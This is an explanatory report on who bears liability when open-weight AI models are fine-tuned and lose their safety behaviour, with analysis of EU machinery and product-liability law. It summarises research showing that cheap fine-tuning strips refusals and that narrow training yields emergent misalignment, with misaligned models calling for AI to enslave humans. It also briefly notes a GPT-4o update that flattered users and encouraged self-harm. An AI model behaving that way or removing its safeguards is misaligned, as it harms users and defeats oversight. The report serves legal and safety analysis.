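# Substantial modification and liability for fine-tuned open-weight AI models

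## Open-weight models, fine-tuning and product liability

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters, called weights, anyone can download, run and change. The developer is the party that trained the model and published its weights. A fine-tuner is anyone else who changes those weights, usually by fine-tuning, which means training the model further on a smaller set of data. Businesses fine-tune general models for particular jobs such as legal drafting or customer service. Fine-tuning can also weaken or remove a model's safety behaviour, which is its trained tendency to refuse dangerous requests and avoid harmful answers. If someone is then hurt, a court may have to decide whether the developer, the fine-tuner, both or neither must pay damages.

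Liability for fine-tuned open-weight models depends in large part on product liability law, which covers harm from defective products. In Europe, the main text is the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), which applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. A 1985 directive still governs older products. In the United States, the rules come mainly from state courts.

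### Weights, safety training and fine-tuning

A modern AI model is a network of simple processing units, and a weight is a number that sets the strength of a connection between them. Training adjusts the weights when the model makes a mistake. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a scientific assessment by more than 100 experts, divides training into stages. In pre-training, the developer runs billions or trillions of examples of text, pictures or sound through the network to produce a "base model" with broad knowledge. Post-training shapes how the model behaves. The developer may train it on selected examples, or reward answers that people prefer and penalise those they don't.

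OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes two open-weight models. The larger has 116.8 billion parameters and took 2.1 million hours of processor time on specialised chips to train. It is a 60.8 GiB file that runs on a single graphics processor. OpenAI filtered hazardous biological material out of the pre-training data, and in post-training it taught both models to refuse requests for things like illicit advice. Those refusals are stored in the same parameters as everything else the model learned, so further training can disturb them.

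A company that runs a closed model on its own computers can add protections outside the weights, such as a filter that blocks harmful requests and answers. Downloaded weights don't include those protections. OpenAI warns in the model card that businesses may need to add their own safeguards to match those around its hosted products.

Fine-tuning repeats the last stage of a model's training with another party's data and for that party's aims. It costs far less than building a model, and much of the value of open weights comes from it, because developers cannot themselves adapt a model to every under-resourced language or every hospital's medical notes. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) describes the many parties that fine-tune models, which range from individuals to large corporations. Some deliberately raise the risk by removing safeguards,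 while others raise it by accident. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites research, since extended by many experiments, in which well-meaning users weakened a model's safety training through small, apparently harmless changes that standard tests often missed.

People have also deliberately fine-tuned many open-weight models to perform harmful tasks or to disable their safeguards, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) update on technical safeguards.

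An open-weight model has published weights, but it is not necessarily open source. The developer may keep the training data and code private, or may attach a licence that forbids certain uses, and Meta restricts its Llama models in this way. Such a licence gives the developer grounds for legal action against a fine-tuner who ignores it, but it does not stop the model from running, and Özcan and colleagues consider enforcement weak in practice.

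### Why nobody can recall a published model

A developer that publishes a model's weights can't recall them the way a carmaker recalls cars with faulty brakes, or correct the model for every user at once, as the host of a closed model can. It can publish a safer version later, but it can't make anyone switch. Hosting sites such as Hugging Face can take a model down, which puts off casual users, but anyone who kept a copy can upload it elsewhere. In 2024 the NTIA, a US government agency that advises on telecommunications policy, gave the example of the French company Mistral AI, which released its Mixtral 8x7B model over BitTorrent, a file-sharing network in which users pass copies directly to one another.

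Developers acknowledge all this. OpenAI wrote that determined attackers could train away the refusals in its own open-weight model, and that it could not then add protections or revoke access. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter that Meta, OpenAI, Google and many other companies also signed, describes released weights as "beyond the original developer's control" and modified versions as difficult to trace or reverse. The signatories still oppose a ban, arguing that defenders against cyberattacks need capable models too and that outside researchers find and repair flaws that a closed developer might miss.

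In a lawsuit, such statements could help either side. A developer can cite them to show that it had no control over what others did to the model after release. An injured person can cite them to show that the developer knew before release how easily others could remove the safeguards, and that the release would be permanent. These disputes matter more as open-weight models improve, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) puts advanced open-weight models only several months behind the best proprietary ones.

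### Contract, negligence and strict liability

An injured person can look for compensation under several branches of law, which differ in who can sue and in what they must prove.

A buyer can sue the seller for breach of contract if the goods are not what the seller promised to supply, but this claim is normally available only between the parties to the contract. Sharkey (2024), in *Products Liability for Artificial Intelligence*, recounts how this limit dominated American product cases in the nineteenth century. The driver of a defective car had a claim against the dealer who sold it but not against the manufacturer, and an injured pedestrian had no contract with anyone. In *MacPherson v. Buick* (1916), a New York court dropped the requirement of a contract and let the injured driver sue the manufacturer directly for negligence.

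Negligence is a failure to take reasonable care. Courts judge the defendant's conduct by what the defendant knew or should have known and which precautions a careful firm would have taken. If a developer tested its model as thoroughly as anyone could reasonably demand but missed a dangerous flaw, a negligence claim fails.

Under strict liability, a manufacturer must pay for injuries caused by a defect in its product, even if it was careful. Wagner (2024), in *Next Generation EU Product Liability*, traces the idea to Roger Traynor, a judge on the California Supreme Court, who set it out in a separate opinion in *Escola v. Coca Cola Bottling Company* in 1944 and won the court's support for it almost twenty years later in *Greenman v. Yuba Power Products*. Traynor's main argument was that an injury can fall very heavily on one consumer, while a manufacturer can insure against such losses and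 spread the cost over all its customers through the price.

The American Law Institute, a body of lawyers that publishes influential but non-binding summaries of the law called Restatements, adopted the idea in 1965 as section 402A of its Second Restatement. CALI's torts casebook chapter *Product Liability Based on Dangerous or Defective Condition* includes the section, which makes a commercial seller of an unreasonably dangerous defective product liable even if the seller "has exercised all possible care" and even if the victim never bought anything from it. The vast majority of states adopted the section.

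Under the directive's strict liability regime, the claimant must still prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them, although some presumptions can help. The regime also retains elements of negligence. Wagner describes the 1985 directive as a compromise in which industry accepted liability that was strict in name. In return, courts were to judge a product by the circumstances when it was marketed, and producers had a defence for dangers that nobody could have discovered at that time. The 2024 text keeps both the time-of-marketing test and the defence, in altered form.

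The routes can coexist. The European Union's directive does not affect a victim's national claims in contract and negligence, and it prevents a manufacturer from excluding its product liability to the injured person by contract. American scholars disagree about which route suits AI best. Sharkey favours product liability, partly because the threat of lawsuits pushes manufacturers to keep testing after release and reveals information about risks. Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, prefers negligence as the main basis, arguing that it is more flexible and takes better account of the benefits that a general-purpose model brings to people other than its maker.

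### Defects and the moment of release

American courts sort product defects into three kinds. The American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law Third, Torts*, which succeeded section 402A in 1998, has a separate test for each.

- A **manufacturing defect** is a departure from the intended design. The standard example is a single bottle with a hairline crack that explodes in a customer's hand. A corrupted copy of a model's weights would be a rough equivalent.
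- A **design defect** affects every unit, because the plan itself is unsafe. Under the Third Restatement the claimant must show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced a foreseeable risk. Sharkey notes that few courts have adopted this demanding version, but most weigh the design's risks against its usefulness in some way. A claim that a developer should have trained refusals that are harder to remove would belong here.
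- A **warning defect** is a missing or inadequate instruction about a foreseeable danger. A developer's silence about the effect of fine-tuning on refusals could lead to a claim of this kind.

Only the test for manufacturing defects is fully strict. For design and warning defects, weighing the design against its alternatives or judging whether the warning was reasonable is close to asking whether the maker behaved reasonably. The directive has no such categories. Under its single standard, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires.

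Both systems give great weight to the product's condition when it left its maker. Under the Third Restatement, the product must be defective "at the time of sale or distribution". Section 402A covers a product only if it is expected to reach the user, and does reach the user, "without substantial change in the condition in which it is sold". *Ford Motor Co. v. Ledesma*, a 2007 Texas case that CALI reprints, shows why timing can decide a claim. Tiburicio Ledesma crashed a three-month-old pickup truck, and both sides agreed that its rear axle assembly had come apart. Ledesma argued that a badly made part gave way and caused the crash, while Ford argued that the crash broke a sound part. The Texas Supreme Court ordered a new trial because the jury had not been required to decide whether the part departed from Ford's specifications. The court listed as a further requirement that the product was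 already defective when it left the manufacturer.

The rule exists because a manufacturer can inspect and correct a product before release but can usually do little afterwards. Wagner treats the idea that liability should follow control over the risk as the central principle of the new EU law. Software has often given manufacturers more control than they used to have. The maker of a self-driving car, for example, decides how it drives and can update it years after the sale. The directive therefore lets a court consider what happens after a product goes on the market, for as long as the manufacturer keeps control of it. Releasing open weights instead reduces the developer's control, because it gives the user nearly all the power to change the product.

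They also make it hard to say what condition the product was in at release. The developer's published model refused dangerous requests, and the altered copy answers them. On one view, the fine-tuner created the danger later. On another, it was there from the start, because the developer released a model whose refusals anyone could train away. Much of the legal argument depends on which view is adopted.

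### The central question and four cases

The central question is who is liable when a fine-tuner removes a safeguard. The fine-tuner might replace the developer as the liable party, or both might be liable, in which case the victim could claim from either. The fine-tuner might also escape liability, perhaps because the law covers only commercial suppliers, leaving the victim to claim from the developer or from nobody. EU law approaches the problem through "substantial modification", a later change so significant for safety that the product counts as new. US law approaches it through the alteration defence, in which a manufacturer argues that someone changed the product after sale and that the change caused the injury. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists accountability for harmful modifications of open-weight models among the unsettled problems for policymakers.

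Four hypothetical cases illustrate the question. Each begins in 2027, when a developer publishes the weights of a capable model that reliably refuses dangerous requests, and ends with a physical injury that would not have happened if the model had still refused. The cases differ in what the fine-tuner intended and in how the altered model reached its user.

1. **The careless company.** A company fine-tunes the model on harmless customer-service data. It does not notice that the refusals have weakened, and it sells the result as a chatbot. The chatbot gives a customer a dangerous answer that the original model would have withheld, and someone is hurt.
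2. **The deliberate company.** A company removes the refusals on purpose and sells the result. A customer obtains dangerous help from it, and someone is hurt.
3. **The hobbyist.** A private individual strips out the refusals and uploads the altered weights for anyone to download, free of charge. A stranger downloads them and uses the model, and someone is hurt.
4. **The private user.** A person downloads the original weights, strips out the refusals at home, shares the altered model with nobody, and hurts someone with its help.

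## How fine-tuning weakens safety behaviour

The hobbyist, the private user and the deliberate company remove a model's refusals on purpose, while the careless company loses them without noticing. Researchers have produced both outcomes many times. They usually give a model the same dangerous requests before and after fine-tuning, and use another AI model to judge how often it complies.

### Removing refusals on purpose

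*Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (Qi, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) reports the best-known experiment, though the models it used are now dated. They were GPT-3.5 Turbo, a closed OpenAI model that customers could fine-tune through a paid online service, and Llama-2-7b-Chat, an open-weight model from Meta. Both were tested on 330 harmful requests covering eleven kinds of use that the two companies prohibited. Fine-tuning on ten harmful examples, at a cost of less than $0.20, undid most of GPT-3.5 Turbo's safety training. The table gives the share of requests whose responses received the worst possible score, before and after fine-tuning.

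| Training data | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Llama-2-7b-Chat |
|---|---|---|
| Ten harmful examples | 1.8% → 88.8% | 0.3% → 50.0% |
| Ten examples of obedience, with no harmful content (highest rate reached) | 0% → 87.3% | 0% → 72.1% |
| Alpaca, a public set of ordinary instructions | 5.5% → 31.8% | 0.3% → 16.1% |
| Dolly, another such set | 4.5% → 23.9% | 0.6% → 12.1% |

Fine-tuning Llama 2 on the ten harmful examples updated its weights only five times. Meta and OpenAI had used thousands or millions of examples to make their models safe, and Qi and colleagues concluded that this safety training had changed the models fairly shallowly.

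Both models are long out of date, but newer ones have the same weakness. The broadest test so far is *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), led by the University of Waterloo in Canada and FAR.AI, a non-profit research group. Earlier studies used attacks and scoring that differed too much to compare, so *TamperBench* tested nine kinds of tampering on each of 21 open-weight models. The models had up to about eight billion parameters and came from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families. They included five versions of one Llama model that other researchers had hardened against tampering. Six of the attacks retrained the model on harmful data, two retrained it on harmless data, and one disturbed the model's internal signals as it ran.

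For each pairing of model and attack, the team tried 40 combinations of training settings and kept the most harmful result. They scored harmfulness from 0 to 1, with higher scores for answers that were more compliant, specific and convincing. A result counted only if the model kept at least 90% of its original score on a test of general knowledge and reasoning. Without this condition, the harmfulness scores can mislead. When the team pushed Qwen3-8B towards harmful answers with no such limit, its accuracy on the knowledge test fell from 59% to 18%. A model in that state may comply with every request but give a criminal little practical help.

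All 21 models reached a worst-case score above 0.74. Among ordinary models of seven or eight billion parameters, worst-case scores ranged from 0.86 to 0.90. A smaller set of trials on larger models gave similar results, including 0.93 for Llama-3-70B-Instruct after training on only 64 harmful examples. These are results that a persistent person can achieve, and a hobbyist's first attempt might do less damage.

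Removing a model's refusals may release little dangerous ability if the model is weak, but a good deal if it is strong. *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, also from FAR.AI, compared models of 0.5 billion to 405 billion parameters with and without their safeguards, on tests of biochemical and hacking ability. The difference between the two versions was greater in larger models.

### Losing refusals by accident

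The Alpaca and Dolly datasets contain ordinary requests and helpful answers, the kind of material companies routinely use for fine-tuning. Fine-tuning on them reduced safety in every test Qi and colleagues ran, though by much less than fine-tuning on harmful data. Larger adjustments at each step and smaller batches of examples generally reduced safety further, so a company's technical choices affect how much safety the model loses. Qi and colleagues gave the example of an educational chatbot for high-school students whose maker trusts the original model's safety training too much, and they mentioned legal liability as a possible result.

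Later work confirms the pattern on newer models and other kinds of data. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports that Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct became substantially less safe after training on school mathematics problems. In TamperBench, Llama-3-8B-Instruct had an average harm score of 0.35 after the harmless attacks and 0.85 after the malicious ones. *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (2026) found that fine-tuning also suppressed refusals in models that process sound, even though the models could still detect harmful requests.

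Researchers do not agree on why this happens. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) reviews earlier explanations, including overly aggressive training settings and a few unusual training examples that conflict with the safety training. It proposes instead that refusing depends on a mechanism near the model's output, which ordinary training disrupts. This would fit the audio result and explain why safety can often be restored afterwards.

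A careful fine-tuner can limit the damage. Qi and colleagues mixed examples of proper refusals into the Alpaca data, which cut GPT-3.5 Turbo's share of harmful responses from 31.8% to 19.7%, still well above the 5.5% measured before fine-tuning. *RefusalGuard* proposes a training method that protects the internal structure behind refusals. In the mathematics tests, this method preserved safety much better than standard fine-tuning. But the developer of an open-weight model has no technical means of making fine-tuners take these steps.

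### Emergent misalignment

Besides weakening refusals, fine-tuning on a narrow task can cause broad bad behaviour, which is called emergent misalignment. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming tasks in which every answer contained a security flaw and didn't mention it. They then asked the model questions unrelated to programming. It gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, compared with 0% for the original model, and the rate rose to about 50% with the newer GPT-4.1. Some answers called for AI to enslave humans, and others gave dangerous advice in response to harmless questions.

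The team compared this with several control models. Training on secure code did not produce the effect, and neither did training on the same insecure code when the user had explicitly asked for it, for instance to teach a class. The researchers therefore suspect that the apparent intent behind the answers matters. Models trained to drop their refusals complied with harmful requests but did not turn broadly hostile. The models trained on insecure code usually still refused openly harmful requests, so a company that checked only its chatbot's refusals could pass a model that volunteers harmful advice.

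Other teams have produced the effect with bad medical advice, risky financial advice and reckless sports tips, with misaligned answers in up to 40% of cases. A few bad records in a company's large archive of customer advice may not be enough to cause it, since Betley and colleagues cite experiments in which at least 75% of the code examples had to be insecure before the effect appeared. They also caution that their tests may not predict how much harm a model would do in practice.

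Researchers disagree about how robust the effect is. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reproduced it but found it very sensitive to minor features of the training data. A handful of good examples seemed to correct the misaligned models almost at once, but differences in answer length explained most of the apparent improvement. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) criticise the standard way of measuring the effect. Many studies use only from fewer than ten to about fifty questions, and their results depend on which AI model grades the answers. They can also misclassify a loss of ability as bad intent.

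Their replacement test has 3,202 items covering eight kinds of bad behaviour, and they applied it to eight open-weight models and thirteen training sets. For twelve of the sets, they also trained a matching model on the same prompts with good answers. These control models showed almost no emergent misalignment, which suggests that the bad answers cause it. Fine-tuning on sound data can still weaken a model's refusals, but there is much less evidence that it makes a model broadly harmful.

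### What a developer can do before release

The most promising protection is to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model from the start. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (*Deep Ignorance*, 2025) trained several models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on ordinary data and some on data without text related to biological threats. They used a keyword list to flag suspect documents, and in one version a small AI classifier then reviewed some of them. The filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used for training, and the filtered models did as well as the unfiltered one on unrelated subjects.

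The researchers then tried to teach the filtered models the missing material. The models resisted up to 10,000 training steps on about 300 million tokens (words or fragments of words), more than ten times what the best methods applied after pre-training could withstand. Harmless fine-tuning on encyclopedia text did not restore the knowledge either, although it quickly undid the rival method. The careless company's customers could therefore lose the refusals but would still have a model that never learned the most dangerous material.

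The filtered models could still use dangerous information when someone supplied it, for example through a search tool, and no defence in the study survived fine-tuning combined with supplied information. The filter also removed many harmless documents. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) concludes from several studies that filtering works for whole fields of science but not for tendencies such as toxicity or the willingness to refuse. It also cites a finding that OpenAI's filtering for gpt-oss was ineffective. It suggests that results may depend heavily on how a developer filters the data, but model cards rarely give enough detail to check.

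Glarou and Jaggi (2026) combined filtering with active suppression in *DETER*. At regular intervals during pre-training, they added a step that made the model worse at the unwanted subject, using medicine as a harmless stand-in. An attacker needed 2.09 million tokens of medical text to bring their largest model, which had about one billion parameters, up to the level of an unfiltered model, compared with 0.10 million after filtering alone. General performance barely changed, though the model did somewhat worse in biology, the subject closest to medicine. The advantage over filtering alone grew with model size, from about three times for the smallest model to twenty for the largest.

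Even so, two million tokens is only about fifteen or twenty books of text. The figure for filtering alone is also surprisingly low compared with the 300 million tokens in *Deep Ignorance*, but the two teams ran different tests. Glarou and Jaggi tested how well a model predicts medical text, while O'Brien and colleagues tested its answers to questions about biological threats. An expert witness who quotes either number would have to explain the test that produced it.

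Tamper-resistant training tries to protect the finished model instead, for example by simulating attacks during safety training, but its record is poor. According to Casper and colleagues, inventors of such methods often report resistance to thousands of steps of hostile fine-tuning, but outside testers find that the best methods resist only several hundred. In TamperBench, a hardened Llama model called TAR lowered the worst-case harm score by 0.12, but its accuracy on the general knowledge test fell from about 45% to 18%, partly because its answers did not follow the required format. Two other methods cut the accuracy of Llama models below 10% and still left average harm scores of at least 0.70 under malicious attack.

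Hossain and colleagues got one better result, against a much weaker attack with at most 64 training steps and only 2% harmful data. After some tuning, a defence called Booster reduced the harm score from 0.56 to 0.07 on Qwen3-8B, but only from 0.56 to 0.41 on a Llama model. Such a defence might protect a company that fine-tunes lightly on slightly contaminated data, but it did almost nothing against the full-strength attack.

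Developers can also attack their own model before release to see how harmful it could become. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* treats testing under malicious fine-tuning as necessary for any worst-case assessment of an open-weight model. Testing does not make the model safer, but the developer can use the results to judge the risk of releasing it. Few developers report such tests. Casper and colleagues read the documentation of the ten most-downloaded model families of 2025 and found them described only for gpt-oss. The documentation for six families mentioned some safety-related selection of training data, and none mentioned tamper-resistant training or staged release. Developers may have taken precautions that they did not document.

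In a staged release, the developer first offers the model to a small group or through its own servers, and publishes the weights only after watching how people use it. While the model is hosted, the developer can reverse a harmful update, as OpenAI did in April 2025 when an update to GPT-4o turned out to flatter users excessively and encourage self-harm. Staging delays the release, and it offers no further protection once the weights are public. More elaborate arrangements, such as keeping part of the model on the developer's servers, slow the model down, and attackers may be able to reconstruct the missing part.

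### Predictability, cost and safer designs

Predictability matters to a court because a defendant may argue that nobody could have foreseen the loss of safety. That argument is very weak when the removal was deliberate, since fine-tuning was shown to remove safety behaviour in 2023 and TamperBench found no exception among 21 models. When the loss is accidental, it is predictable that safety will weaken, but much less predictable by how much. In Qi and colleagues' tests, safeguards on some subjects, including malware and fraud, were consistently more vulnerable than those on others.

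The first results on emergent misalignment surprised even specialists in February 2025, but a developer or fine-tuner working in 2027 could hardly call it unknown. Forecasting it for a particular model is harder. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) found that a model's internal activity before fine-tuning could partly predict which questions it would later answer badly, but an ordinary company could not yet run this as a check.

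Removing a model's safeguards is cheap. The well-known $0.20 figure was the price of a hosted service in 2023, whereas someone with open weights pays for computing time. Casper and colleagues estimate that even thousands of steps of fine-tuning may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. The long attack in *Deep Ignorance* took about 17 hours on two high-end processors, which is still within reach of a determined individual. Finding suitable training data might be a bigger obstacle, but nobody has established how much it slows people down. Many users don't need to fine-tune a model themselves, because thousands of text models with disabled safeguards are already available to download.

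Safeguards on specialist knowledge can apparently be made harder to remove with modest extra computing, though the evidence comes from fairly small models and harmless stand-ins for dangerous knowledge. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) adds some support from biology, reporting that removing viral proteins from the training data made models worse at viral proteins and left their other abilities intact. No published method for protecting refusals has withstood a full-strength attack while keeping the model useful. If the law treats a removable safeguard as a defect at all, this evidence would help a claimant harmed with the aid of rare biological knowledge more than one harmed by advice that any general model could give.

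These experiments measure models' answers, and none traces a physical injury to a particular modification. Other kinds of real misuse are well documented, and Casper and colleagues report that modified open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material. Connecting one victim's injury to one altered file is much harder. Fine-tuning or merging models can make the hidden marks that identify a model undetectable. With little computation, statistical tests can check whether two given models are related, but investigators cannot yet search a platform the size of Hugging Face that way, and these methods mostly cannot handle models blended from several parents.

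## Substantial modification in the EU machinery rules

EU machinery law has a detailed test for when altering a machine makes someone its manufacturer. The test applies to a language model only if the model is part of a machine or is a safety component, meaning a separately supplied part that protects people. A chatbot on an ordinary computer is neither, so none of the four cases falls under the machinery rules. The rules are still relevant here because they deal with the removal of a machine's guard, which is a close physical parallel, and because other EU laws also use the concept of substantial modification.

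### From guidance to a legal definition

Under the 2006 Machinery Directive, a manufacturer checks a machine against EU safety requirements and attaches the CE mark to show that it complies. Owners often upgrade machines later, and the directive gave little guidance on whether the upgraded machine needed a new mark. The Law Society of Ireland, in *The EU's Machinery Directive is being updated*, describes considerable doubt and confusion among machine users.

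Insurers and trade associations also offered decision aids. The engineering company refers its customers to a seven-step plan from a German accident insurer. According to the company's summary, a change is substantial if it creates new or higher risks that the manufacturer did not foresee and that simple measures cannot remove. The Dutch industry association FME published similar guidance in *Transformation of machinery* (2024).

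*The ‘Blue Guide’ on the implementation of EU product rules 2022* (European Commission, 2022), which does not bind courts, covers modified products of every kind. The law firm Hogan Lovells writes in *New EU Blue Guide June 2022* (2022) that "important changes or overhaul" can turn an existing product into a new one, and that a change of software can be enough. Another firm, Cooley, notes in *The New Blue* (2022) that a substantial modification after sale could require a new assessment of whether the product complies.

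By then a legal definition was already under negotiation. The Commission's 2021 draft, reproduced in EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2021)202* (2021), covered changes "by physical or digital means". In *1 Amendments of Geoffroy DIDIER related to 2021/0105(COD)*, Didier, a member of the European Parliament, proposed instead to cover an unforeseen change in a machine's specific application if the machine's compliance with safety requirements "may be affected". Fine-tuning could easily affect compliance, but under this proposal it would not have counted if the machine kept the same application. The final definition does not require a new application, but it sets a stricter test for the effect on safety.

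### The definition applied to a robot arm

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), or Machinery Regulation, replaces the 2006 directive on 20 January 2027. Suppose a factory buys a robot arm that packs boxes after that date. The manufacturer has built in an open-weight model that controls the arm and has learned to keep it below a speed limit when people are near. The factory fine-tunes the model on its own packing data to pack more boxes per hour. The arm now works faster, but it no longer stays below the limit when people are near.

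The arm is machinery because it is a powered assembly of linked parts, at least one of which moves, joined for a specific application. The model alone does not meet this definition, so the legally relevant change is the change to the arm, and the relevant plans are those of the arm's manufacturer, not the model's developer.

Fine-tuning is a change by digital means, so it can be a substantial modification even if nobody physically alters the arm. The change must also come after the machine is first supplied or first used in the EU, as it does here. The date the developer published the weights doesn't matter. If the factory had built the arm itself and fine-tuned the model before first using it, the factory would be the original manufacturer, because the regulation also covers businesses that make machines for their own use.

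The next condition is that the arm's manufacturer had not foreseen or planned the change. If the manual invites customers to fine-tune the model on their own products, the factory can argue that the manufacturer planned for this and that the manufacturer's risk assessment should have covered it. According to the recitals, the explanatory paragraphs that precede the articles, the assessment should address software developments foreseen when the machine goes on the market.

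The case is harder when a manufacturer never mentions fine-tuning but could easily have guessed that customers would try it. If "foreseen" includes anything predictable, many such changes would fall outside the definition, because published research on fine-tuning makes them predictable. The wording supports a narrower meaning, since "foreseen" stands beside "planned" and the regulation uses a different phrase, "reasonably foreseeable", for behaviour that a manufacturer ought to predict. On that reading, the factory's unannounced fine-tuning satisfies the condition.

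The change must also affect safety by creating a new hazard or increasing an existing risk. A hazard is a potential source of injury, while risk combines the probability of an injury with its severity. The moving arm was already a hazard, but at a higher speed it is more likely to hit someone and will hit harder, so the risk has increased. The risk might not have increased if a separate electronic limiter still capped the arm's speed regardless of the model's output.

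The last condition is the most awkward one for software. The increased risk must require one of two kinds of extra protection:

- **Stability or strength.** The machine needs additional measures to keep it stable or mechanically strong. The factory might have to bolt the arm to the floor, for example, because its faster swings could tip it over.
- **Guards or protective devices.** The machine needs an additional physical barrier or another device that reduces the risk, and fitting it "necessitates the modification of the existing safety control system".

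If the factory must install a scanner that detects people and connect it to the system that stops the arm, the change is substantial. If a plain fence would be enough, or if the factory only needs to reload the original weights, it probably isn't. Fine-tuning could therefore make an arm much more dangerous without being a substantial modification, if the only remedy needed is to undo the fine-tuning.

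The recitals are looser and refer only to "new significant protective measures". A market authority could argue that retraining the model to respect the limit is such a measure, but a recital can only help interpret an article, not replace its wording. The factory wants to keep the extra speed, so it will probably need the scanner, and the change will then count as a substantial modification.

### Removing a physical guard

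Now suppose the model stays the same and a worker unscrews the fence around the arm. The change is physical, it comes after sale, the manufacturer did not plan it, and it increases the risk. But the remedy is to screw the fence back on, which does not require changing the control system, so the definition, read literally, may not cover this change either. The definition would apply if the factory reorganised the work so that people had to reach into the space around the arm, and then replaced the fence with a sensor-operated stop.

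In both versions, the result depends on the new protection that the altered machine needs, and the seriousness of the lost safeguard is not enough to decide it. But the factory can easily see that a fence is missing, while it may discover the model's new behaviour only by testing it. A fence can also be removed without affecting the rest of the machine. The model's caution and packing skill share the same weights, so changing one may affect the other.

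Manufacturers must design fixed physical guards so that they can be removed only with tools, and must ensure that no guard or protective device is easy to bypass. Removing an open-weight model's refusals also takes tools, in a sense, but they are inexpensive.

### The modifier's duties and the private exception

If the change is substantial, the factory counts as a manufacturer of the modified arm. It must assess the risks, make the arm meet the safety requirements, and prepare technical documents and instructions. It must also carry out a conformity assessment, the formal check of compliance, and declare "on its sole responsibility" that the arm complies. It must keep the documents for at least ten years, and must correct, withdraw or recall the arm if it has reason to believe that the arm does not comply. If the arm is one machine on a production line, these duties cover only the machines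 whose safety the change affects.

Public authorities enforce these duties, and national law may include criminal penalties for serious infringements. An injured worker who wants compensation has to rely on other law. The original manufacturer remains responsible for the arm as first sold, despite the modifier's new status.

Importers and distributors face a lower threshold. They take on a manufacturer's duties if they modify a product in such a way that its compliance "might be affected". A dealer that fine-tuned the arm's model before reselling the arm could take on those duties even if the arm needed no new scanner.

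The rules make an exception for non-professional users who substantially modify their own machines for their own use. Someone who fine-tunes the model in a hobby robot at home therefore does not become a manufacturer. The factory also keeps its arm for its own use, but it cannot use the exception because it is running a business. The exception also would not protect a hobbyist who altered a robot to give it away.

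The private user in the fourth case resembles the exempt owner. The hobbyist in the third case is harder to classify, even if the altered weights were meant for robot arms, because uploading a file does not modify anyone's machine. The person who installs the file fits the role of modifier better. If that person is also a private owner, there may be no one who takes on a manufacturer's duties for the change.

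### Foreseeable misuse and tampering

Reasonably foreseeable misuse is use outside the instructions that may result from "readily predictable human behaviour". The manufacturer must allow for it in the risk assessment and must design the machine to prevent abnormal use that would create a risk. Under the regulation, the manufacturer must first remove the hazard or minimise the risk through design, then add protective measures, and only then warn users about the remaining risks. A warning in the manual that fine-tuning may disable the speed limit would not be enough if the manufacturer could have put the limit where fine-tuning cannot change it.

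The recitals limit non-compliance to conditions of use that could result from behaviour that is both lawful and predictable, and it is debatable whether retraining a model is "use". However, the manufacturer has separate duties concerning tampering. It must protect safety-critical software and data against accidental or intentional corruption, and the machine must collect evidence of any intervention in its software. The control system must withstand reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts by third parties. It must also prevent operators from changing settings or rules, including while the machine is learning, if the change could lead to a hazardous situation.

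An arm whose only speed limit is in weights that the customer can retrain would have difficulty meeting those requirements. The original manufacturer could therefore be in breach for making the limit easy to remove, even if the factory is also found in breach for failing to reassess the arm after changing it.

### Safety components with self-evolving behaviour

A safety component, which can be software, performs a protective function, is marketed separately, and is not necessary for the machine to work. A separately marketed model that detects people and slows the arm would be a safety component. The model that steers the arm probably would not be, because the arm needs it to work.

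A general-purpose open-weight model doesn't qualify either, unless its developer designed or intended it for a safety function. The regulation therefore doesn't normally apply to the model's developer, and the company that builds the model into a machine is responsible for complying.

Stricter rules apply to safety functions that rely on machine learning and have "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour", whether they are in a separate component or built into the machine. A notified body, an independent assessment organisation, must be involved, as the European Commission's *10th meeting of the Commission Expert Group on Machinery* (2026) confirms. Manufacturers of machines outside the regulation's special categories assess their own products. The same rules apply to anyone who modifies a machine, so the factory might need an outside assessment if its fine-tuned model performs a safety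 function.

It is unclear whether "self-evolving" includes a model whose weights stay fixed once the machine is running. The recitals exclude software that cannot learn or evolve and only executes programmed functions. A model with fixed weights only partly fits that description, because it learned its behaviour in training but does not continue to learn in operation.

The Commission is preparing a non-binding guide to the regulation that may help. According to IBF Solutions' *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, the Commission's expert group approved the guide's first four chapters on 5 November 2026. One of them explains the rules on tampering, but none covers substantial modification. The drafting group had not fully agreed on the text about AI safety functions by October.

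### The 2026 digital omnibus

Industry bodies tried to postpone some of these rules, warning in the *Request for postponement of the application of cybersecurity and AI-related provisions* (2025) that the requirements might be interpreted and applied in different ways. At its April 2026 meeting with experts, the European Commission foresaw no delay to the cybersecurity provisions, and the starting date is still 20 January 2027. Machines that lawfully entered the market before then can remain on sale.

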